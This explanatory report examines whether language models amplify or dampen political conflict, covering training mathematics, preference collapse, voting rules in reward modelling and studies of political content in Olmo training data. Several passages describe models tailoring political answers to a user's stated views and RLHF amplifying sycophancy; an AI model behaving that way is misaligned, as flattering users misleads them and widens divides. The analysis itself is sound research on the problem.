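# Do Language Models Amplify or Dampen the Political Conflicts in Their Training Data?

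## What it means to amplify or dampen a political conflict

A large language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them political questions that they might once have taken to a newspaper, a search engine or a friend. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI's and Google's systems. The models learn from books, websites and forums in which people disagree about abortion, taxes, immigration and many other issues. Researchers have therefore asked whether the models' answers reproduce that disagreement, exaggerate it, soften it or favor one side, and whether the people who read the answers end up further apart.

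Language models can respond to the same dispute in different ways, as two studies of abortion show. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the opening words "Abortion access in America should be" to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The base model, which had been through only the first stage of training, continued with "a right, not a privilege". The instruct model, which was trained further to act as an assistant, called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments for and against. A model's answer can also vary with the views a user has stated. Timoneda had scripted users discuss abortion with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, state their views over several turns, and then ask whether it should be legal. Strong liberals were told that it should be legal in nearly all cases, while strong conservatives were offered a compromise. The average answer ranged from 8.40 at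 the liberal end to 4.82 at the conservative end, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

On abortion, the models advocated for one side in one case, listed both sides' arguments in another, and gave different people different answers in a third. Because the comparison covers two different models, it doesn't show how either one developed. The results still make it hard to describe "the model's position" without specifying the version and the user.

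A user's politics can reach a chatbot in several ways. The scripted users above never named a party but revealed their opinions in conversation. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, signaled the user's politics more directly by putting a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each item. Some products also carry information over from earlier conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used two such features of ChatGPT, its memory and the custom instructions a user can write.

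### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. After each batch of guesses, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the tokens that came next become a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more specialised "midtraining" text and then another 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle longer documents.

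The result is a base model, which only continues text. Timoneda gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model is likely to follow with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is. On politics, its output depends on what kind of document the opening words resemble. An opening that sounds like a campaign leaflet tends to produce more leaflet text, and the same opening can produce a different continuation each time it is run. The disagreement in the training text survives in a base model as a range of more and less probable continuations.

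Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model requests paired with good answers and train it to produce those answers. Timoneda cites teams that used only about 13,000 pairs, and even 1,000. Such small numbers suggest that this stage mostly teaches the model how to respond, since its weights already contained facts such as Paris being the capital of France.

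Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to one prompt and human raters rank them from best to worst. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. Methods vary between models. Llama 3.1, as Tam explains, went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (the model writes several answers and the best become new training examples) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Many recent models also learn from rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Nobody can write such a test for whether abortion should be legal,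 so preference training on contested political questions still depends on the judgment of raters, or of AI models standing in for them.

Those judgments follow written rules as well as the raters' own tastes. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Someone has to decide which political questions have a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing, and how an assistant should treat a user who disagrees with it. Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them, which is the usual explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the view its user has expressed or is thought to hold. After training, companies add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and filters that block or change some answers. Timoneda points out that companies disclose only part of this process, so an outsider usually cannot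 tell which step produced a given political behaviour.

The stages also matter for the question of whether more capable models make political conflict better or worse. "More capable" can mean larger (having more weights), newer, or more heavily post-trained. The last sense has become more important because improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international scientific assessment of that name. The three usually arrive together. A company's new release may have more weights, fresher text, different raters and a rewritten rulebook, and any of these could change its political answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) describes a design that separates size from post-training by treating size as one variable and comparing base and instruct versions of the same model. Claims about "more advanced models"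 that are based on successive releases deserve more caution, particularly since a company can redo the post-training, and so change the model's political behaviour, without making the model better at anything else.

### Slant, spread, gap and hostility

"Polarization" is a loose word. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, separate nine meanings of it, each with its own measure, and show that for any two of them one can rise while the other stands still or falls. Four quantities are enough for most of the research on language models:

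- **Slant** is the average position of a set of answers on a political scale, for example left of centre.
- **Spread** is how widely the positions vary. (Bramson and colleagues call this dispersion, and keep "spread" for the distance between the two most extreme opinions.)
- **Gap** is the distance between the average positions of two political camps.
- **Hostility** is dislike or abuse of the other camp, in text or in people's attitudes.

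In an invented example, four people from a Left party and four from a Right party place themselves on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). A researcher then has a model answer as each of the eight would.

| | The eight people | The model's eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left party | −9, −3, −1, +5 | −5, −5, −4, −4 |
| Right party | −5, +1, +3, +9 | +1, +1, +2, +2 |
| Slant (overall average) | 0 | −1.5 |
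| Spread (standard deviation) | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Gap (between party averages) | 4 | 6 |
| Hostility (answers that insult the other party) | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The model has moved the average to the left, cut the spread by nearly half and removed the insults, but it has also pushed the parties further apart. A researcher who accurately measured only the spread or only the tone would report that the model dampens conflict, while one who accurately measured only the gap between the parties would report that it amplifies conflict.

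The arithmetic behind this is simple. With two camps of equal size,

spread² = (average spread² within the camps) + (gap ÷ 2)².

For the people, that is 29 = 25 + 4, where 25 is the variety within the parties and 4 is the variety between them. Opinions within a party vary so much that a Left voter at +5 stands well to the right of a Right voter at −5. For the model's answers it is 9.25 = 0.25 + 9, so nearly all the variety is now between the parties, and the eight individuals have become two party types. If the variety within each party had stayed the same, the gap and the spread would have risen or fallen together. They can move in opposite directions because disagreement within the parties has shrunk. Bramson and colleagues count that loss as a form of polarization in its own right, reasoning that a camp with varied opinions has more members who might find common ground with the other side.

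The gap also depends on which party each voter belongs to. Suppose the Left voter at +5 and the Right voter at −5 swap parties. No opinion changes and the spread is still 5.4, but the gap grows from 4 to 9. Political scientists call this sorting. A model does something similar when its answer assigns every view to the party most associated with it, which widens the gap even if plenty of people hold each view.

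Systems that behave very differently can have the same average slant. Timoneda describes three imaginary systems on the abortion scale. The first declines every question, and the scorer records each refusal as a 5. The second always endorses a middling policy. The third gives liberals a pro-choice answer and conservatives a pro-life one. All three can average 5, though perhaps no user of the third ever receives an answer that scores 5.

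Of the four quantities, "amplify" and "dampen" apply most naturally to gap and hostility. A slant favours one side, which may be objectionable, but if every answer moves left by the same amount, the camps are no further apart. A smaller spread is harder to judge because it can mean that either extreme views or minority views have dropped out. If a model's picture of Republicans omits the views of moderates, for example, a moderate Republican might not consider the conflict dampened.

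### Disagreeing and disliking

Research on people also separates positions from feelings. Ideological polarization is a widening gap between camps in their views on issues, while affective polarization is growing dislike between the camps, whatever their views. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) traces affective polarization to party membership as a social identity. On this account, people divide others into an in-group and an out-group, and feel warmer toward the in-group and colder toward the out-group even where the two differ over little. The paper treats the two kinds of polarization as related but distinct, and notes that dislike can grow in some settings while differences over policy shrink.

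The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other. Someone who gives 75 and 30 scores 45. Because the score is a difference, it doesn't show how warmly someone feels towards either party. If a conversation with a chatbot left that person cooler towards both parties, at 60 and 15, the score would still be 45. If it left them cooler only towards their own party, the score would fall even though they felt no warmer towards the other. Other researchers ask whether the other party's supporters are honest or selfish, how people would feel if their child married one, or how much money they would entrust to one in a game.

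The distinction between hostility and disagreement on issues matters for language models because politeness is much easier to train. An assistant that never insults anyone may still give users new arguments for what they already believe, and so widen the gap on the issues. Or it could courteously explain the other side's reasons, and so reduce dislike without changing anyone's mind about policy. To find out whether either happens, we have to measure the effects on people rather than count rude words in the model's output.

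### Compared with what?

A model amplifies a conflict when the conflict is larger in the model's answers, or after people have read them, than in some baseline. Studies use different baselines, and the choice can reverse the finding.

The same answers can amplify or dampen a conflict depending on what they are compared with. The invented model's answers put the two parties 6 points apart. The gap among the public was 4 points, so the model amplifies the conflict relative to public opinion. But people who write about politics at length may well hold stronger views than people who do not. If the parties were 10 points apart in the text the model learned from, it dampens the conflict relative to its training data. A third comparison is with what the model's users would otherwise have read or watched. If they would have spent the time with party newspapers that stand 14 points apart, the model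 has made what they read less polarized, but if they would all have watched the same national broadcaster, it has made their information more polarized.

The training text is the right baseline for measuring what training does. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares models' stances on policy issues with those of documents in the data. This method requires access to the data, which developers of open models such as Olmo 3 release but most commercial companies do not. Unlike a poll, it also counts documents rather than people, so a blogger who posts often can outweigh many voters who never post.

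Comparing a model with the public instead tests whether it represents people fairly. Törnberg and Schimmel, for instance, compare models' answers with those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans on 1,540 survey questions. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. The finding depends on which public is surveyed and when. Their surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and cover only the United States, and an answer near the American centre may be well to the right of the centre elsewhere.

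The most important comparison for judging a model's effect on society is with what users would otherwise have read, but it is also the hardest to observe. An assistant, as Timoneda stresses, composes a new answer for each user, usually in private, whereas a newspaper prints one text for all its readers and a social media feed selects from existing material for each person. Nobody can look up what an assistant's user would have done instead. Experimenters can approximate the comparison by randomly assigning some people to a chatbot and others to an article, a conversation with a person, or nothing. Whether the chatbot then appears to inflame or calm conflict will depend partly on which alternative the control group received.

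## What the mathematics of training predicts

Each stage of training has a target that can be written in a line or two of mathematics. The target shows what training moves a model toward, though real models often stop short of it. It also shows what would have to change for the model's political answers to be different.

### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the model's penalty for each guess is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, after some opening words, 60% of the documents in the training text go on to support view A and 40% support view B. A model that gives A the probability q has an average penalty of

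−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is exactly 0.6. A model that put 90% on the majority view would get a penalty of 0.98, worse than the 0.69 for treating the views as equally common. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the mix of views in its text.

That mix depends on the context. If 90% of the documents that open like a union newsletter support A, and 20% of those that open like an employers' briefing do, the best predictor supports A at those same rates when it continues each kind of document, which preserves the 70-point gap. An ideal base model therefore neither amplifies nor dampens the conflict relative to its training text.

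Readers may still see text that is more one-sided than the model's probabilities suggest, because the software that runs a model usually adjusts those probabilities before it draws each token. It raises each one to the power 1/t, where t is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. The temperature does not change the model's weights, so two researchers can measure different spreads in the same model by choosing different temperatures.

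Temperature also acts on tokens, not opinions. For example, the answers supporting B might all begin with the same word, which has a probability of 40%, while the answers supporting A are split evenly among three opening words at 20% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of B rises to 57%, and near zero the model always supports B, even though the answers supporting A originally had a total probability of 60%.

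### From raters' votes to the model's answers

Preference training has a different target. The procedure looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The starting model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the new model's answers. Developers include it to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and β sets how heavily it counts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem:

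new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". DPO has the same optimum. (Several of the papers below use β for the inverse of this quantity, or for something else altogether. Here a small β always means a weak pull towards the starting model.)

The rewards come from raters' votes by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

share of raters preferring A to B = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)].

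If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Preference training then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power 1/β. A starting split of 60/40, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 2.25 to 1 (about 69/31) at β = 1 and about 86 to 1 (99/1) at β = 0.1.

The table adds two variations to this example.

| Raters' preferences | Answers | Starting shares (%) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
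|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A to B | A / B | 60 / 40 | 69 / 31 | 99 / 1 |
| 40% prefer A to B | A / B | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 3 / 97 |
| 60% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer a balanced answer to A | A / B / balanced | 54 / 36 / 10 | 53 / 24 / 23 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 99.9 |

When most raters oppose the majority view in the training text, the answers at β = 0.1 follow the raters, and the majority in the training text has very little effect. When the model can also write a balanced answer, nearly all its answers become balanced, even though the starting model wrote that answer only a tenth of the time. The same formula yields one-sidedness or uniform balance, depending on what raters reward. Both outcomes nearly eliminate the spread, so a researcher who measured only the spread could not tell them apart.

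The change Tam observed in Llama 3.1's answers on abortion looks like the balanced case. But supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples could also have produced it, and we cannot tell from the formula which stage did.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case where minority preferences virtually disappear from a model's answers. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Without a penalty for distance from the starting model, the model maximizes its reward by always giving the first answer, which scores slightly higher. With the penalty, and a starting model that produces both answers equally often, the formula gives a 60/40 split at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

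*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes this effect as raising the raters' vote shares to the power 1/β. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, so the power is between 10 and 100. If two views start out equally common in the model's answers and β is 0.1, a view that 80% of raters prefer ends up in 99.9999% of answers.

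A second distortion comes from the starting model. Even at β = 1, the formula multiplies the raters' shares by the starting shares, so the result matches the raters only if the starting model gave all the answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues stress that a perfect reward model would not fix this. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the answer gets longer. If so, the finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because people can express one view in thousands of wordings of different lengths.

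Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Both of these papers attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximization itself and argues that the penalty counteracts it. The formula supports parts of both accounts, because β controls both how strongly the model favours the highest-reward answer and how closely it stays to the starting model. As β falls towards zero, only the highest-reward answer remains, and the reward is clearly the cause. Raising β slows the collapse but brings back the starting model's mix of views, which may differ from the raters' mix.

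The proposed remedies separate these two jobs. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the optimal model gives answers in the shares implied by the reward model. In their experiments, a measure of the mismatch between the trained model's shares and those implied by the reward model fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Slocum and colleagues use separate settings for variety and for the pull towards the starting model. With variety set to 1 and the pull to 0.1, the 60/40 example ends at about 61/39 instead of 99/1.

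In practice, they found that pushing variety that far lowered quality and that a middle setting worked best. They also point out that some disagreement among raters is error. Raters in the dataset they used disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and favouring the majority filters out some of the mistakes. This is a good reason to favour the majority in votes about whether a summary is accurate, but a much weaker one in votes about abortion. A reward model trained on both kinds of vote cannot separate them.

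### Pooling raters who disagree

The calculations above assume that one set of rewards can explain all the votes, but raters with different politics may rank several answers in ways that no single set reproduces. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. It scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

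Suppose 55% of raters like A best, then the balanced answer, then B. The other 45% like the balanced answer best, then B, then A.

- The balanced answer beats A with 45% of raters and B with all of them, for a Borda count of 72.5%.
- A beats each of the others with 55%, for a count of 55%.
- B beats A with 45% and the balanced answer with nobody, for a count of 22.5%.

The balanced answer receives the highest reward, although a majority would choose A over it. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that Borda count tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to and to rank divisive answers lower. Critics complain that it favours bland options. This tendency toward compromise is one explanation of why preference training might lead chatbots to give balanced political answers even without instructions to do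 so.

This result can change if developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training the reward model, as many do. According to the survey, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests and ranks first. The same raters with the same opinions can therefore produce a balanced model or a one-sided one, depending on a data-processing step that few people would regard as political.

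The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the starting model produces ten paraphrases of A, one balanced answer and one answer for B, the balanced answer is compared mostly with versions of A. Its Borda count drops to 50%, while each version of A scores about 51%. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but it requires someone to define resemblance.

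Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. If A's supporters in the example falsely ranked B above the balanced answer, the balanced answer's count would fall to 45% and A would win. A company's paid raters may have little motive to do this, but activists who knew their feedback was training a popular chatbot might have more.

Votes also don't record how much people care. A 50/50 vote may come from raters who are nearly indifferent or from two camps that each find the other's answer intolerable, and the reward gap is zero in both cases. This is a serious omission for a study of political conflict, because the two populations differ in how strongly they disagree. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that one comparison from each rater cannot distinguish the two populations, but two from each can, under certain conditions.

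Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much such losses could reduce users' average satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any permitted model could give users to the average satisfaction the method delivers. Some distortion is unavoidable. With standard RLHF or DPO, it can grow exponentially as raters' choices become more decisive, but with Nash learning it grows only in proportion. Instead of giving each answer a single score, Nash learning trains a model whose answers would, on average, win at least half the votes in head-to-head comparisons with those of any rival model.

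Nash learning does not necessarily protect minority views. If one answer beats all the others head to head, and nothing ties the model to its starting point, the model gives that answer every time (A in the example). It mixes answers only when majorities run in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the probability of such a circle somewhere in the votes approaches one as the pool of raters grows. That proof concerns preferences in general, but circles cannot arise if everyone's views line up on one left–right scale and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their own position. Some political disputes come close to that pattern.

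### When agreement with the user pays

A prompt often reveals what the user thinks, and raters may reward answers that agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the prompt conveys, but the central result applies to any yes-or-no feature of an answer. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let M₁ be the average of exp(reward ÷ β) among the agreeing answers, M₀ the same average among the answers that correct the user, and M the average over all answers. Then

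change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) ÷ M.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If p is zero, agreement stays at zero. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers earn more reward on average. When β is small, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can determine the outcome. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 2. Corrections earn more on average. With equal starting shares, agreement falls to 38% at β = 1 but rises above 99.9% at β = 0.1.

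In this account, the reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The resulting bias toward agreement need not lean left or right. Suppose Left users state view A and Right users state view B, the starting model agrees with each user 60% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer whichever view it supports. At β = 0.1, the share of answers supporting A rises from 60% to 99% for Left users and falls from 40% to 1% for Right users. The gap between the two groups' answers grows from 20 percentage points to 98. With equal numbers of users on each side, the overall split stays at 50/50, so a test of average slant would not detect the change. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) make the general point in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model's answers can reflect the diversity of a population while each user sees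 only their own opinion.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then optimized for reward in another way, by having a model write several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on those where correction had.

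The second group of questions was larger, so these reward models favoured correction more often than not. Political opinions may be a harder case, because raters often have no correct answer to reward. A preference for balanced answers would have the opposite effect. The experiment measured neither effect.

It is also uncertain why raters would favour agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, and they prove that the right penalty stops agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example of the Left and Right users, a penalty of ln 1.5 would cancel the reward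 gap and return agreement to its starting rate of 60%, so some sycophancy would remain. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and an answer can side with a user through its choice of facts without saying that it agrees.

### Training on several rewards at once

Another proposal, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), is to train a small collection of weighted reward models instead of one for everyone. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60/40 between answers A and B, five equally weighted models would match that split if three scored A higher and two scored B higher. The method doesn't require knowing which rater cast which vote or sorting raters into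 parties beforehand.

Finding a perfectly calibrated collection of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but the researchers prove that a small collection can come close. The number of models required grows only in inverse proportion to the error developers will tolerate. Developers can also remove models with extreme preferences with a limited loss of accuracy. In experiments, the collections matched raters' disagreements more closely than any single reward could.

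Each reward model then trains its own language model, and the effect on political conflict depends on how a company uses the set of models. Picking one at random for each request, according to the weights, would preserve the raters' 60/40 split (the aim of distributional pluralism). Showing several answers together, or merging them into one, would give each reader both sides, which is close to the aim of Overton pluralism. Choosing the model that best fits the user would widen the gap between Left and Right users, much as sycophancy does. The researchers keep the set small partly because highly personalized models could become echo chambers.

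### Real raters, real settings and written rules

The formulas make predictions from vote shares, which outsiders rarely know. The people who rate answers are seldom a representative sample of the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled votes of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit voting rule rather than society's preferences. A broader pool of raters would only partly help. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries whose preferences about AI answers varied with the person and the context. It also cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

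The values of β used in practice are also hard to interpret. *Olmo 3* and *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report on open post-training methods, both list a β of 5 for DPO, but they use a version of DPO that divides β by the length of the answer. The effective value for a 500-token answer is about 0.01, so the listed value does not rule out preference collapse, even though it seems far too high. Training also stops well before the theoretical optimum if scores on other tasks begin to fall, as *Olmo 3* reports they eventually did. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change better than its size.

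Developers choose β for reasons unrelated to politics. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a recent open model, compared a range of values by average benchmark score. *AGPO* (2026) found that removing the penalty worked best for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A setting that suits mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, could erase legitimate disagreement if a developer used it for political questions.

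Written guidelines can also override raters' own opinions. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts or community standards, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The social-choice results matter most for the third role, where the aim is fairness between voters. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an influential early example of RLHF, used raters in the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they selected raters partly for agreeing with their own judgments. Anthropic's early work, by contrast, mostly left raters to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In Anthropic's later constitutional method, an AI model applies written principles to the answers, and humans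 do not vote on individual cases.

A rule can influence a model far more than a modest majority of opinion can. If a guideline calls for balance on contested issues, and 95% of raters follow it and choose the balanced answer over A, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the balanced answer by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. In theory, the trained model would favor the balanced answer even if the starting model wrote it only once in a million attempts. In practice, the starting model must write balanced answers often enough for raters to see them, and raters must agree on which answers count as balanced.

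## Comparing the training data with the model's opinions

An ideal base model would reproduce the mix of views in its training text. To check whether a real model does this, researchers need a way to measure political opinion in a collection of text too large to read. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, describes one. The paper's first version (September 2025) covered Olmo 2. The revised version covers Olmo 3 and adds two models trained on other collections, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

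### Political text in six collections

Four of the six collections come from Olmo 3's training, one each from pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The other two are RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon 2, and the Pile, used to train Pythia. Classifying 100,000 documents took about a day on one processor, so the researchers classified samples. For Olmo 2, they drew about 300,000 documents from 22.4 terabytes of pretraining data, with every document equally likely to be selected.

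Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their instructions defined "left" as close to the US Democrats and "right" as close to the Republicans. They listed partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), policy positions and the choice of what to cover as signs of political leaning. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the researchers kept the left or right label.

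On average, only 5.4% of documents in the pretraining collections were political, and in the post-training collections only 2.46% were. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining collections, but was 4.47 in the preference data and 6.29 in the supervised fine-tuning data.

The labels contain many errors. On news articles that experts had rated by hand, each model on its own identified only about half of the left-leaning articles, compared with roughly 70% of the right-leaning ones, and it tended to label the ones it missed as neutral. If the same happens in training text, the true imbalance is larger than the reported one. The models also labeled about one in ten neutral articles as political. Around 95% of a pretraining collection is neutral, so the same error rate there would produce more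 "political" documents than the researchers found in total. The rate must therefore be much lower for recipes and product pages than for news, but a test on news articles can't show how much lower.

Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from news outlets whose political lean they knew. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three collections that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning.

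Left- and right-leaning documents also come from different parts of the web. In the Olmo 2 data, blogs supplied a larger share of the right-leaning documents, and prominent news outlets supplied a larger share of the left-leaning ones. In the more heavily filtered midtraining text, those outlets made up 14% of left-leaning documents and 1% of right-leaning ones. A filter that favours professionally edited prose could therefore change the political balance unintentionally. So far the effect seems modest. The four pretraining collections in the revised study were filtered differently, but on each issue the researchers measured, all four lean the same way, though sometimes to different degrees.

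### What a correlation of 0.88 can hide

Left and right are crude labels, so the researchers also classified documents by whether they supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. The two models they tested for this had an average precision of 0.77 and 0.78, so nearly a quarter of the stances the models assigned were wrong. To find the trained models' own positions, the researchers used statements from European voting advice applications, the quizzes that match voters with parties.

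Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 mostly took the side that was more common in their data. They favoured welfare spending, environmental protection, minority rights and international cooperation, and opposed free-market economics, immigration limits and budget cuts. On law and order, most of the collections and most of the models leaned only weakly.

Across seven pairings of a model with a collection, the average correlation between the two sets of stances was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The highest was 0.96, for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest was 0.66, for Pythia, which gave so many invalid answers that the result was not statistically significant.

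Each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue, so the uncertainty is large. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings also involve versions of Olmo 3, so the seven cover only three independent families of models.

A bigger problem is that a correlation shows whether the issues line up in the same order, but not whether the model is more extreme than its data (amplifying) or less extreme (dampening). The document counts for Olmo 2 illustrate this. The table gives the percentage of documents supporting each policy, out of those that took a side.

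| Policy | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 79 | 97 | 93 |
| Expanded welfare state | 77 | 92 | 89 |
| Open foreign policy | 62 | 86 | 80 |
| Law and order | 42 | 31 | 39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 41 | 16 | 32 |
| Liberal (free-market) economic policy | 24 | 29 | 23 |
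| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 22 | 23 | 11 |

A model that supported each policy exactly as often as the pretraining documents do would have a correlation of 1 with them. So would a model that moved every figure halfway towards 50%, although it would have softened every stance. A model that always took the majority side, supporting the first four policies every time and the last four never, would eliminate every minority view and still have a correlation of 0.93. The correlations that Ceron and colleagues report are compatible with all three kinds of behaviour.

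The results also don't show that the data caused the opinions, as the researchers stress. The pretraining collections have such similar stances (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's opinions would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Something the collections share, such as the habits of people who publish in English online, could explain the result even if no single collection mattered much.

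### One-sided examples in fine-tuning

The finding most relevant to amplification is that Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data were significantly more one-sided than the pooled pretraining collections on five of the eight issues: welfare, foreign policy, the environment, liberal society and migration. The preference data were more one-sided on three: welfare, liberal society, and law and order.

Because supervised fine-tuning also works by predicting the next token, a model that learned the Olmo 2 examples perfectly would go from supporting environmental protection 80% of the time to 97%. Its opinions would be more slanted and less spread out than those in the pretraining text. The study did not measure the gap between political camps or the hostility in the text, so its results don't show whether those would change too.

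The examples behind these percentages are few and unusual. In the Olmo 2 sample, only 84 fine-tuning documents took a side on foreign policy and 104 on migration. Of all the stances in that sample, 58% concerned "liberal society", compared with 28% in the pretraining sample. The topics among Olmo 3's politically labelled fine-tuning documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". Many of these documents may be safety examples that teach the model to refuse to insult a group of people, rather than arguments for a party's programme. A classifier that detects progressive language would label both kinds of document as left-leaning. A model might also generalise from one kind to the other, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether it does.

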